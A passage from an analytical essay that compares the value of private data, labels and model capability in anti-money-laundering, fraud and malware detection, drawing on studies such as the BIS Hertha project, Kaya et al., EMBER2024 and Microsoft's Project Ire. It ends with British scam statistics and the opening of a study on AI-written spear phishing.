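| Bank | Deep learning | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Payment system | Boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Payment system | Deep learning | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Both | Boosted trees | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Both | Deep learning | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The BIS's headline result is that network data improved the banks' overall performance by 12%, from 0.44 to 0.50 with boosted trees (14% using the rounded figures). However, a later chart of what should be the same results puts the banks' score without network data at 0.48, which would make the improvement only about 4%. The BIS does not explain the difference. In the other two arrangements, the boosted trees' overall score is 91% to 93% of their score on known schemes. For the banks, it is 92% using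 the chart's 0.48 and 85% using the table's 0.44, so the chart may be right.

The 12% figure is safer as a claim about the number of accounts found. When each model could flag 1% of accounts, the banks found 44% of the criminal accounts alone and 49% with network data. These figures are consistent with the results for known and new schemes.

### Which mattered more

Across all schemes, adding network data to the banks' boosted trees raised average precision by 0.06, switching to deep learning without new data raised it by 0.04, and doing both raised it by 0.09, if the lower of two starting figures is right. If the higher one is right, the gains were 0.02, zero and 0.05. Data helped a little more than the model, but the difference is too small to settle the general argument.

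The pattern is clearer when known and new schemes are separated. On known schemes, switching the banks from boosted trees to deep learning lowered their score slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49, while network data raised the boosted trees' score to 0.55. On new schemes, the model mattered more. Deep learning alone raised the banks' score from 0.12 to 0.19, while network data alone raised it by 26%, to 0.15. Using deep learning on the network data raised the score another 60%, to 0.24.

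A more capable model also made up for much of the payment system's more limited data. With boosted trees, the payment system did worse than the banks on every group of schemes. With deep learning, it came close to the banks' overall score and beat them on new schemes, although it still had no data on customers' identities, cash withdrawals or other payment methods.

The payment system improved from 0.40 to 0.46 with the same data, so its boosted trees had not reached the detection ceiling for that data. Some of that gain may have come from differences in what each model could read, since the BIS describes the deep-learning models as finding relationships in raw transactions. Improvement after adding data is weaker evidence that the ceiling rose, because extra fields can also help a model find patterns that were already in the original data. In this case the ceiling very probably did rise,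 since a bank's own records don't show what a customer's contacts do with accounts elsewhere.

The network data helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, doubling average precision for some of them. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash and electronic payments, where much of the evidence lay outside the payment system. Banks that replaced their own scores with the payment system's did worse than before. Banks that combined the two scores with a fixed rule did worse than banks whose models used past cases to learn when the payment system's score was useful.

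### What the labels were worth

The team also tested the payment system's data without labels, using Isolation Forest, a method that looks for accounts unlike the rest. It found 6% of the criminal accounts, while boosted trees trained on labelled cases found 39% by flagging the same number of accounts. Random selection would have found about 1%, so looking for unusual accounts helped slightly, but about 94% of Isolation Forest's alerts were false.

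Labels helped even with the three types of scheme they did not cover. The labelled model found 31% of the accounts in those schemes, while the unlabelled method found 5%. This is probably because the schemes shared warning signs with the labelled ones, such as large cash deposits and money sent straight back. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the comparison does not measure the value of labels alone. But the gap is much larger than any difference between the two labelled models in the experiment.

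A payment system does not have these labels. Banks investigate accounts and learn which alerts were right, so the payment system would depend on them to report back. The BIS suggests buying or borrowing labels from third parties or the police, or starting with synthetic ones.

### What the synthetic data leaves out

Hertha's labels were complete because the team created the crimes, but no real bank has complete labels. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023), which introduced another simulated dataset, AMLworld, points out that real labels typically miss much of the laundering. Hertha's BIS report cites a Europol estimate that countries recover less than 2% of criminal money flows. If most crimes are never labeled, a model trained on that data would learn to treat many criminal accounts as innocent. The gap between 39% and 6% is therefore probably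 wider than it would be in a real payment system.

The schemes came from published reports and expert advice, so they contain patterns experts already know. The simulated criminals also never reacted to the detector. Leaving three types out of training tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar schemes, which is easier than handling criminals who are trying to evade it. A real laundering network could copy the payment habits of ordinary customers, or move to cash if banks began to use network data.

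The data also covered a single country, modelled on the United Kingdom, and had no business accounts. Companies receive money from many people and pay many others, which resembles some of the laundering schemes, so leaving them out probably made detection easier. Hertha is therefore better evidence of the relative value of data, labels and models in one controlled setting than of how much crime a bank would catch.

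### Language models without past cases

Hertha's main models all learned from the simulated banks' records. General language models allow a different comparison, because they are trained mostly on text and have no training on a bank's own customers. If general capability could make up for a lack of private cases, these models should do reasonably well.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested six open-weight language models on four public fraud datasets. Each model read a description of a payment and gave it a risk score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as a prediction of fraud. They then repeated the test, this time also showing the model the 20 past payments most similar to each new one and whether each was fraudulent. They limited each description to the ten most informative fields, which they had chosen by training a conventional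 model on the labelled data.

The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high. The boosted trees and TabM, a neural network for tabular data, learned from all the labelled payments in the training set.

| Model | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PAYSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no past cases | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
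| GPT-OSS-120B, 20 similar cases | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3-12B, no past cases | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3-12B, 20 similar cases | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Without past cases, no language model scored above 0.14 on any dataset. Model size made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04 on IEEE-CIS, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.03. Given similar past cases, several language models came close to the conventional models, and a few beat the boosted trees on the simulated CCFRAUD data, but TabM stayed ahead on all four datasets.

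One fraudulent payment, a credit card purchase of about $12 by someone with a Gmail address, shows how past cases helped. GPT-OSS-20B first scored it 2 because the amount was small and the email provider was reputable. After seeing similar payments, the model scored it 4, because most past payments that combined Gmail, a credit card and a high value in one of the coded fields had been fraudulent. The first judgement was sensible in general but wrong for that dataset, and the model could not have known this from the payment alone.

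Some of the improvement came from little more than copying the labels of the retrieved examples. Gemma 3-12B relied largely on the proportion of frauds among the 20 examples. The PAYSIM test had only 13 frauds, and for 11 of them every retrieved example was also a fraud, so a simple vote among similar payments would have done well there without a language model. On IEEE-CIS, the most realistic of the four datasets, the best language model reached 0.66, against 0.82 for TabM.

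The test also put the language models at a disadvantage. Two of the datasets, including IEEE-CIS, hide the meaning of their fields behind names such as "C13", so the models could make little use of general knowledge about fraud. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from three small language models on loan defaults, using data with readable fields. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, they scored 0.61 to 0.67 without learning from any past loans. Boosted trees trained on about 317,000 loans scored 0.73, and averaging their predictions with those of the best language model lowered the score to 0.70. Loan default is not fraud, and borrowers do not usually disguise their income to look like someone else's. Still, the result suggests that general knowledge has some predictive value when the fields have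 plain meanings.

### A larger test on money laundering

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, October 2026) compared language models with boosted trees on the AMLworld data. The main test set contained about a million transactions, of which 0.12% were criminal. Asking a language model about each one would have cost too much, so the researchers kept all 1,251 criminal transactions, sampled 2,502 legitimate ones, and weighted the results to estimate performance on the full set.

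Seven open-weight language models read a text description of the accounts and payments surrounding each transaction. Their estimated F1 was between 0.23% and 0.25%, about the same as the 0.246% that a rule flagging every transaction would have scored. The boosted trees scored 68.1%, with 85% precision and 57% recall. Most of the language models found nearly all the criminal transactions, but only by also flagging most of the legitimate ones. On a second dataset with even less crime, the boosted trees' F1 fell to 28.6%, and the language models were again no better than flagging everything.

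These scores exaggerate the gap. The researchers' descriptions did not mark which transaction the model should judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases they omitted that transaction. The models still raised many false alarms when it was present, but nobody could reliably do this task without knowing which payment to judge. The boosted trees received calculated fields that directly counted several of the laundering patterns. The researchers also chose the trees' alarm threshold using the test answers, which inflates their score.

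In Nitarach and colleagues' study, 12 worked examples did not make the language models better at detection, although similar examples had helped in Tan and colleagues'. Nitarach and colleagues showed the same 12 examples every time, eight of them to illustrate types of laundering. Tan and colleagues chose new examples for each payment from a large store of labelled ones. Choosing examples this way gives a model information about how often similar payments turn out to be fraudulent, but it requires a store of labelled payments.

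The researchers also tried three more capable models on 198 transactions, 176 of them criminal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an F1 of 93.5%, but flagging every transaction would have scored 94.1%. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 172 of the 176 criminal transactions and 20 of the 22 legitimate ones. Under stricter instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 41 criminal transactions and one legitimate one, so it may have been able to distinguish some criminal transactions from legitimate ones, but it is hard to be sure with only 22 legitimate cases. Developers have released stronger models since.

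One of the paper's checks shows how easily such a comparison can attribute a gain to the wrong cause. When a language model reviewed certain transactions that the boosted trees had cleared, F1 rose from 68.1% to 87.3%. Replacing the language model with a rule that always answered "criminal" also gave 87.3%. The gain came from the researchers' choice of transactions to review, which they made using the correct answers.

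The researchers also tried to make up for some of the models' missing experience with a written instruction. Regular payments of a fixed amount from one account to many others look like laundering but are often salaries, so they told two of the models to treat such payments as harmless. On average, false alarms fell by 12.8 percentage points, missed crimes rose by 4.9 points, and precision improved by only 1.6 points. The instruction indicated that the pattern could be innocent, but not how often it was innocent among these accounts, which the boosted trees had learned from labelled transactions.

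## Malware detection with and without a vendor's telemetry

Antivirus companies receive reports, called telemetry, from their customers' computers. Outside researchers almost never see these reports, but anyone can collect malware, run it on a test machine and train a detector on the results. Comparing detectors trained on each kind of data is one of the most direct ways to measure how much telemetry helps.

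### From signatures to reputation

Early antivirus products relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that someone has already found and examined. Symantec, the maker of Norton, released nearly 1.8 million signatures in 2008, and they produced about 200 million detections a month. Malware authors responded by generating a slightly different file for each victim or small group of victims, so a signature for one copy often missed the next. They could also test a new file against antivirus products before releasing it.

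Symantec then began to judge files by where they turned up. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a system built on reports of 903 million files from 47.8 million computers whose owners had volunteered to share the data. The system linked each file to the computers that had it and gave each computer a reputation, using a formula that Symantec kept secret. It also used files already known to be good or bad, and treated a file found on many computers as probably legitimate.

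The system then passed scores along the links. A file's score rose slightly for each reputable computer that had it and fell slightly for each disreputable one. The system updated the computers' reputations from the new file scores and repeated the process. In the published formula, each computer that has a file and is certainly good multiplies the odds that the file is good by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. Three such computers raise the odds by about 1%, while a thousand multiply them by about 55.

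This explains why, at a 1% false-positive rate, the system caught 87% of the malware found on at least four computers but only 48% of the malware found on two or three. The published results leave out the files that had appeared on only one computer, which numbered about 850 million, or 94% of the total. These files probably included much of the malware that authors had altered for a single victim, so reputation was weakest against the tactic that had let malware evade signatures.

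Polonium was still a useful addition to Symantec's other methods. The company's experts labelled a sample of files that customers were encountering and found that Polonium raised the detection rate by ten percentage points, but they did not publish the starting rate. Symantec kept collecting data, and a successor described in *Guilt by Association* drew on 119 million computers and 10.1 billion files.

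Google's CAMP, which checked downloads in the Chrome browser, had a much simpler model. The browser cleared about 70% of downloads itself, mostly using a list of trusted sites and publishers. For the rest, it sent Google details such as the web address, the server's internet address, the file's hash and any publisher's signature. Google looked up how many earlier downloads had come from the same source and how many of those had been malicious. A few rules compared these counts with thresholds, and any one rule could trigger a warning.

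Abu Rajab and colleagues preferred rules to a more complex model so that people could understand the system's mistakes. They set the thresholds using only 5,000 labelled requests. A rule strict enough to be right 95% of the time caught less than a fifth of the malware. All the rules together caught about 70% in June 2012, with a false-positive rate of 1% to 2%.

The CAMP study also ran four commercial antivirus engines on about 8,400 programs that CAMP had flagged. The best engine flagged 25% of them, and all four together flagged less than 40%. This supports the private-data view, because simple rules with Google's records found malware that more elaborate products missed. However, the comparison favoured CAMP. The engines had no network access, so they could not use their vendors' cloud data, and the test began with programs that CAMP had already flagged. On 10,000 programs that CAMP had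 cleared, no engine flagged more than 83.

One fake antivirus campaign shows what the records added. In two weeks it served over 41,000 different files from more than 13,000 web domains, half of which lasted less than seven minutes, but it used only five internet addresses. CAMP also warned users before it had examined any of the files, because it treated a program as suspicious if it was new, unsigned and from an unpopular site. Google could be stricter here than with unknown senders in Gmail because it analysed programs itself instead of relying on users' votes, and because users could keep a file despite the warning.

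### Watching what a program does

Reputation is little help in judging a file that has not been seen on any computer before, so antivirus products also monitor what programs do when they run. The record of a run, called a trace, lists actions such as creating a file, changing a Windows setting or starting another program.

The easiest way to collect traces is in a sandbox, a test machine where analysts run a suspect program and record what it does. Microsoft did this when it "detonated" the Bad Rabbit ransomware. Sandboxes can process huge numbers of programs, and most published detectors of this kind were trained on sandbox traces. The alternative is to record programs on customers' computers, which requires a large user base and permission to collect the data.

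Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured the difference that a vendor's telemetry makes to malware detection. They used about a million traces of 26,000 Windows programs, which an antivirus company had recorded on customers' computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. About 900 of the programs were malware that the company's defences had missed. For comparison, they gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from the same period from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American.

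The experiment covered three published designs, ranging from a simple model that counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace to a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The detectors were trained on programs that first appeared before April 2018 and tested on later ones. The table gives the best results at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training data | Test data | Method | Recall |
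|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | Standard | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | Standard | about 17% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | Improved | about 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | Standard | about 49% |
| Real computers | Real computers | Improved | about 52% |

The test on real computers had about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 legitimate ones, so a 1% false-positive rate means 81 false alarms. At that rate, the standard detector catches about 68 malicious programs when trained on sandbox data and about 196 when trained on data from real computers.

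Even 17% is probably too high. Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each detector and reported the average of the 20 that did best on the real-computer test, a selection that a defender without telemetry could not make. When the researchers instead chose versions of the simple model by their results in the sandbox that had supplied the training data, recall on real computers was 11%. Choosing by results in the other sandbox gave 14%. The same practice also inflates the 49%, but by less.

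### Why the sandbox misleads

Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and stops if it is. This leaves a short trace, so a detector trained on sandbox data learns that short traces are suspicious. On real computers, the shortest traces are no more likely than others to come from malware. In one sandbox the detector caught 90% of malware from families that seemed to hide this way and 83% of malware from other families. On real computers it caught 20% of the first group and 23% of the second.

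The software installed on a sandbox also misleads detectors. The company running the Chinese sandbox had apparently installed a popular Chinese web browser, and some malware attaches itself to whatever programs it finds. The browser appeared in 9% of that sandbox's training traces, all of them from malware. The same happened with Spotify in the American sandbox. On real computers, none of the programs whose traces included the browser or Spotify was malware.

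Sandboxes also miss much of what legitimate programs do. When people used the launcher for Roblox, a game platform, it either updated the game or started it. Neither sandbox started the game, so a detector trained on their traces had no examples of the launcher's main use. Program behavior also generally varies far more across real computers than within a sandbox. On a scale where 0 means identical, traces of programs from the browser maker Opera differed by an average of 0.05 within the Chinese sandbox and 0.69 across real computers.

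### The programs that other defences missed

Antivirus products check files in stages. They begin with lists of known files and signatures, then use models that examine a file without running it, and finally monitor the behaviour of only those programs still in doubt. Kaya and colleagues' data from real computers came entirely from this last stage, while most earlier studies tested behavioural detectors on ordinary collections of malware.

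Malware from no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs in the real-computer test and 5% in the sandbox test. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to match the mix of families on real computers, recall fell from 93% to 63%. Difficult programs therefore account for about 30 points of the fall from 93% to 17%, and most of the rest probably comes from differences between the sandbox and real computers. Training on data from real computers recovered most of the loss from those differences but little of the loss from difficult programs.

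The legitimate programs were also hard to classify. Almost 8% came from Microsoft, and nearly all of those were updates to Windows' own antivirus software, which make the same kind of sensitive changes to a computer as malware. The detector gave these updates about two and a half times the average suspicion score of legitimate programs.

The 49% recall applies only to malware that reaches the last stage, so the whole product can miss far less than half of all malware. If the earlier stages caught 95%, a last stage with 49% recall would raise the total to 97.5%, and one with 17% recall would raise it to 95.9%. Training on data from real computers would then cut the malware that gets through by almost 40%.

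### What the better data was worth

Training on data from real computers instead of sandboxes raised recall by 32 points. Better methods added five points to the sandbox-trained detector and three to the other. More than half of the five-point gain also depended on telemetry, because Kaya and colleagues got it by matching the mix of malware families in the training data to the mix on real computers. When they gave every family equal weight instead, which needs no telemetry, recall fell slightly.

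The other improvements were mainly about reducing overconfidence. When training on sandbox data, the researchers taught the model to give similar results for a program's traces from both sandboxes, so that it relied less on the quirks of either. When training on data from real computers, they did the same with traces from different machines. They also replaced yes-or-no labels with partial ones for doubtful programs. A program flagged by ten antivirus engines, for example, counted as about 0.59 malicious, and one flagged by 20 or more counted as 1.

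These results strongly support the private-data view, but about half of the malware went undetected even with the vendor's data. The antivirus company had the telemetry but missed all of these programs when they first ran. Some of them may be undetectable from the fields in the traces, which did not include network activity.

A vendor today could probably do better than 52%, because the researchers trained on only about 500 malicious programs. In a related experiment, recall rose from 35% with a quarter of the real-computer data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. If each doubling kept adding five points, reaching 95% would take about ten more doublings, or a thousand times as much data, and the gains would probably shrink. Kaya and colleagues also doubt that more data would close the gap. However, their data is from one company in 2018, and they tested only three designs. The simplest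 design did best on real computers, perhaps because the more complex ones needed more examples.

### What open datasets provide

Researchers without telemetry have better public data than they did in 2018. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides labels and computed fields for 3.2 million files, half of them malicious, that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. The files include Windows, Linux and Android programs and PDF documents. Joyce and colleagues could not release the files themselves for legal reasons, but they published code that downloads them for anyone with access to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products.

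The researchers trained ordinary boosted trees on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the next 12. Without tuning, the model caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate. A small company can therefore build a good detector for common malware from open data.

The model would do much worse on the malware that matters most to the last line of defence. The dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Average precision, measured here as the area under the precision–recall curve, fell from 0.997 on ordinary files to 0.57 on these. The fall exaggerates the difference, because half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with only about 2% in the harder one. The model gave a malicious file a lower score than a legitimate one about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% in the harder one, or 15 times as often,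 and this measure does not depend on the share of malicious files.

Open datasets also get many of their labels from vendors. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and legitimate if none did in a scan at least 30 days later. They discarded the files in between, which probably makes the remaining files easier to classify. Kaya and colleagues found that leaving out files flagged by between 1 and 19 products raised recall on real computers from 49% to 67%.

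Labels based on votes can also be systematically wrong. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that several engines can assign a program to the same wrong family, so counting votes does not always correct the mistake. Its own dataset takes family labels only from experts' technical reports and has 8,172 Android samples, about 0.3% of the size of EMBER2024. *MLRan* (2025), which presents a dataset of ransomware behaviour, notes the same trade-off and warns that checking labels by hand can bias the selection.

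Label errors may have been a bigger problem in Kaya and colleagues' study than they thought. They considered the errors minor because old and new labels agreed for 97% of the training programs from real computers. But only about 3% of those programs were malicious, so disagreement over 3% of the labels could affect a large share of the malware. For example, six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data had malware labels, while none of the 29 in the test data did.

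There is still little public data. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) found two public datasets that met its criteria, which included having both malicious and legitimate programs and a family label for the malware. For a real-world comparison, the researchers had to get private data that a security company had used to train its own models. EMBER2024 fills some of this gap, but it describes the contents of files, not how many customers have each file or what the file does on their computers.

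### Language models as malware analysts

Unlike earlier detectors, a language model can read a program's code and explain what it does, which could in principle replace some telemetry. The 41,000 files in the fake antivirus campaign looked different to a signature scanner, but the ones Google analysed all did the same thing, and a capable analyst could have recognised this from the code.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, describes the clearest test of malware detection without telemetry. Project Ire is an AI agent that examines a file without knowing where it came from. It uses decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like readable code, and writes a report with its evidence and a verdict. On a public collection of Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious.

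Microsoft then tried the agent on nearly 4,000 files that none of its automated tools could classify. Precision was still 89% and the false-positive rate was 4%, but recall fell to 26%. These figures imply that about 55% of the files were malicious, so the agent caught roughly 580 of 2,200 malicious files and raised about 70 false alarms. If only one file in 1,000 had been malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision below 1%. The agent was useful because Microsoft's other systems had already classified the easy files.

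Project Ire's results cannot be ranked against those of Kaya and colleagues' detectors, because the files and false-positive rates differ. But both showed a similar drop on files that other defences could not classify. Much stronger models have appeared since August 2025, so Project Ire's 26% is a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

It is also hard to turn general progress into reliable verdicts on malware. Microsoft notes that a malware verdict can't be confirmed automatically, whereas an AI that searches for software flaws can often prove it has found one by triggering it. Many behaviours, such as protection against reverse engineering, appear in both malicious and legitimate software.

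How a defender uses the model also affects accuracy. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) gave six language models the same evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, including the functions each program calls and the text inside it. Each model both gave a direct verdict and, separately, listed claims about the program's behaviour, such as signs that it tries to survive a restart, which a fixed formula turned into a score. Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. However, analysts could inspect the list of claims and apply a new formula to it without running the model again, even after the provider had withdrawn the model.

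Choi gave the models static evidence in the main test and added recorded behaviour for only 20 selected programs, so the study provides little evidence about the value of telemetry. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models on recorded behaviour by asking multiple-choice questions about reports from a sandbox run by the security company CrowdStrike. But the sandbox ran 32-bit Windows 7, an old system, and the test measures how well a model understands a report. A model could answer every question correctly and still be misled about what the program would do on a customer's computer.

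Smaller models that a company might run itself face a more basic problem, which is that malware prompts can be too long for them. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left out the malware part of that test because full prompts could reach 128,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and its models had trained on sequences of at most 8,000. *LCC-LLM* (2026) identifies another obstacle, a lack of training data that connects a program's low-level code with the questions analysts ask about it.

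Open data and stronger models have therefore narrowed the gap most for malware that can be identified from a file's contents. For programs that get past those checks, the best evidence still favours defenders who can record what happens on customers' computers, although none of these studies tested a late-2026 model on such records.

Language models may also improve the labels that everyone depends on. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the company's Project Ire agent had disagreed with a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right. Better labels would help open datasets as well as vendors, but they would not provide the missing traces. Kaya and colleagues could not publish their traces because of the terms under which they had received them, so they offered to run other researchers' detectors on the data and send back the results.

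## Whether stronger models are helping attackers win

The three explanations for defenders' success assume that defenders are winning. They mostly are against stolen-card fraud, since losses are low and falling relative to spending. But losses from authorised scams, in which a criminal persuades the victim to make the payment, have been rising quickly while language models have become cheaper and more persuasive.

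### Two trends in British fraud

Britain has some of the clearest fraud figures because UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, counts the two kinds of fraud separately and includes only losses its members have confirmed. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts card fraud losses at £594.9 million in 2025, slightly below the £618.1 million of 2016. Card spending grew a great deal over that period, so losses fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

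The number of defrauded cards doubled over the same period, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while the average loss per card fell from about £340 to £158. UK Finance credits the smaller losses partly to the one-time codes that banks send for online payments. Criminals get around the codes by tricking customers into revealing them, so even some unauthorised fraud now depends on persuasion. Card issuers have kept total losses low and stable, but they must cancel twice as many cards and refund the customers.

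Authorised scams cost £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. The rise came entirely from some types of scam.

| Type of scam | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Goods that never arrive | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fees | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
| Romance | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
| Posing as the police or a bank | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
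| Fake or altered invoices | £43.1m | £41.3m | −4% |
| Posing as another organisation | £37.2m | £36.9m | −1% |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | £11.9m | £5.6m | −53% |

In the first four types, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, who turns out to be a criminal. In the last four, the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts and diverts the money. These scams made up more than half of losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. Banks have better tools against them, such as checking the recipient's name against the account and showing warnings during the payment.

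In the first half of 2026, the latest period with figures, losses to authorised scams rose by 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2%, to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). A 22% rise implies scam losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million for the second half. Scam losses therefore seem to have jumped in mid-2025 and stayed level since. Recent totals can still be revised. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) first put total fraud losses in the first half of 2025 at £629.3 million, but the latest growth rate implies that UK Finance has since cut this to about £611 million.

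### Reported losses, estimated losses and growing payments

American losses are rising faster. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Online fraud made up $17.7 billion of this. The FBI adds up what victims report, so the total can rise just because more people complain. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About two-thirds of the growth in losses therefore came from extra complaints and the rest from a larger average loss.

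Fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission rose 25% in 2024, to $12.5 billion, although the number of reports barely changed. The commission's upper estimate of the true loss in 2023, including unreported fraud, was about $158 billion, against about $10 billion reported. Estimates like this depend almost entirely on assumptions about victims who don't report. In UK Finance's 2026 report, Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud detection, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion in 2025. Britain's recorded £1.28 billion would be only 0.3% of that, though Britain has about 3% of the world's economy. Recorded losses are a better guide to trends than these estimates, though they leave out a lot of fraud.

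Losses should also grow when people make more payments. UK Finance publishes fraud as a share of spending for cards but not for scams. Its card figures imply that card spending grew by roughly 6% in 2025, so bank transfers would have had to grow about three times as fast to explain the 19% rise in scams. Open Banking (2026) says that banks see fraud growing broadly in line with payments, but this evidence is anecdotal and concerns one young payment method, in which an app or website starts a payment from a British customer's bank account. In Europe too, fraud on bank transfers has been growing much faster than card fraud.

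### Why scams get past the detector

A thief with a stolen password usually leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar phone or a failed identity check. In an authorised scam, the customer logs in from the usual phone, passes the check and approves the payment. Device, location and password look the same as in a genuine payment, so even the best model could detect almost no scams from those fields alone. A bank can still examine the recipient's account, the amount and the pattern of earlier payments.

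Scammers can make the amounts and pattern of payments look ordinary too. UK Finance points out that investment scams often start with small payments, which make later, larger ones look less unusual. In 2025, victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments of about £640 each, an amount many genuine customers send to a friend or relative.

Scammers also persuade their victims where banks cannot observe it. In 2025, 66% of authorised scams started online and 17% by phone or text, so other companies hold most of the evidence. The share of losses whose origin banks could not establish rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

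Labels can arrive even later than chargebacks. A victim of a fake investment may not discover the fraud for months or years, and shame can delay the report further. Many of the scams UK Finance counted in 2025 began before that year.

Warnings do little for a victim who trusts the recipient. Bank staff sometimes do better because they can ask questions. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch for another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van. The scheme behind this call trains branch staff to spot victims and prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025. But only £35.8 million of authorised scam losses went through branches that year, compared with £301.8 million through mobile banking, where there is no member of staff to ask questions.

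### What the British refund rules did

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised scams on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank pays half. The rule gives receiving banks a financial reason to look for the mule accounts that criminals use to collect and move stolen money, though it provides no new data or models.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). It found that monthly scam losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance, however, reported a 19% rise for 2025.

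The two series differ mainly because they date scams differently. Frontier Economics counts a scam in the month the victim paid, and UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case. If a victim paid in 2023 and the bank closed the case in 2025, Frontier Economics counts the loss in 2023 and UK Finance counts it in 2025.

Both sets of figures can mislead. UK Finance's figures for 2025 include old scams, so they are weak evidence of how the rule changed criminals' behaviour that year. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, which gave victims from 2023 about two years or more to come forward but victims from September 2025 only about three months. If a fifth of losses took more than three months to be reported, recent losses would look about a fifth lower even if nothing had changed. UK Finance (2026) made a similar objection, especially about romance and investment scams.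 Frontier Economics acknowledges that its evaluation cannot support conclusions about scams that take a long time to surface.

Frontier Economics has other evidence that the rule helped. Scam payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month, and payment firms said the rule was an important reason for strengthening their controls. The largest falls came at firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rule. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, because those firms had the most room to improve. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year anyway.

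Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. UK Finance found that scam losses on international payments rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million, and that the number of such payments doubled. These payments account for about a fifth of the growth in authorised scams.

The rule cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, on top of the refunds. That is less than the £73 million fall in scam losses, if the whole fall is real and the rule caused it. The benefit to victims is clearer. According to PSR (2026), firms had refunded 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers by March 2026, and there was no sign that people had become much less careful. The regulator planned to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

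Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the latest rise. Cases grew by 25% in the first half of 2026, and 69% of them were purchases that never arrived, which buyers usually notice within weeks. Refunds may have encouraged more victims to report small losses, although the evaluation found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. The rule most likely reduced some scams on domestic transfers in its first year without stopping the broader rise.

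### AI-written phishing

The best-known experiment on AI phishing is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. They emailed 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked a link. For some volunteers, a language model searched for public information about the person and wrote a personalized email.

| Email | Share who clicked |
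|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human help | 56% |

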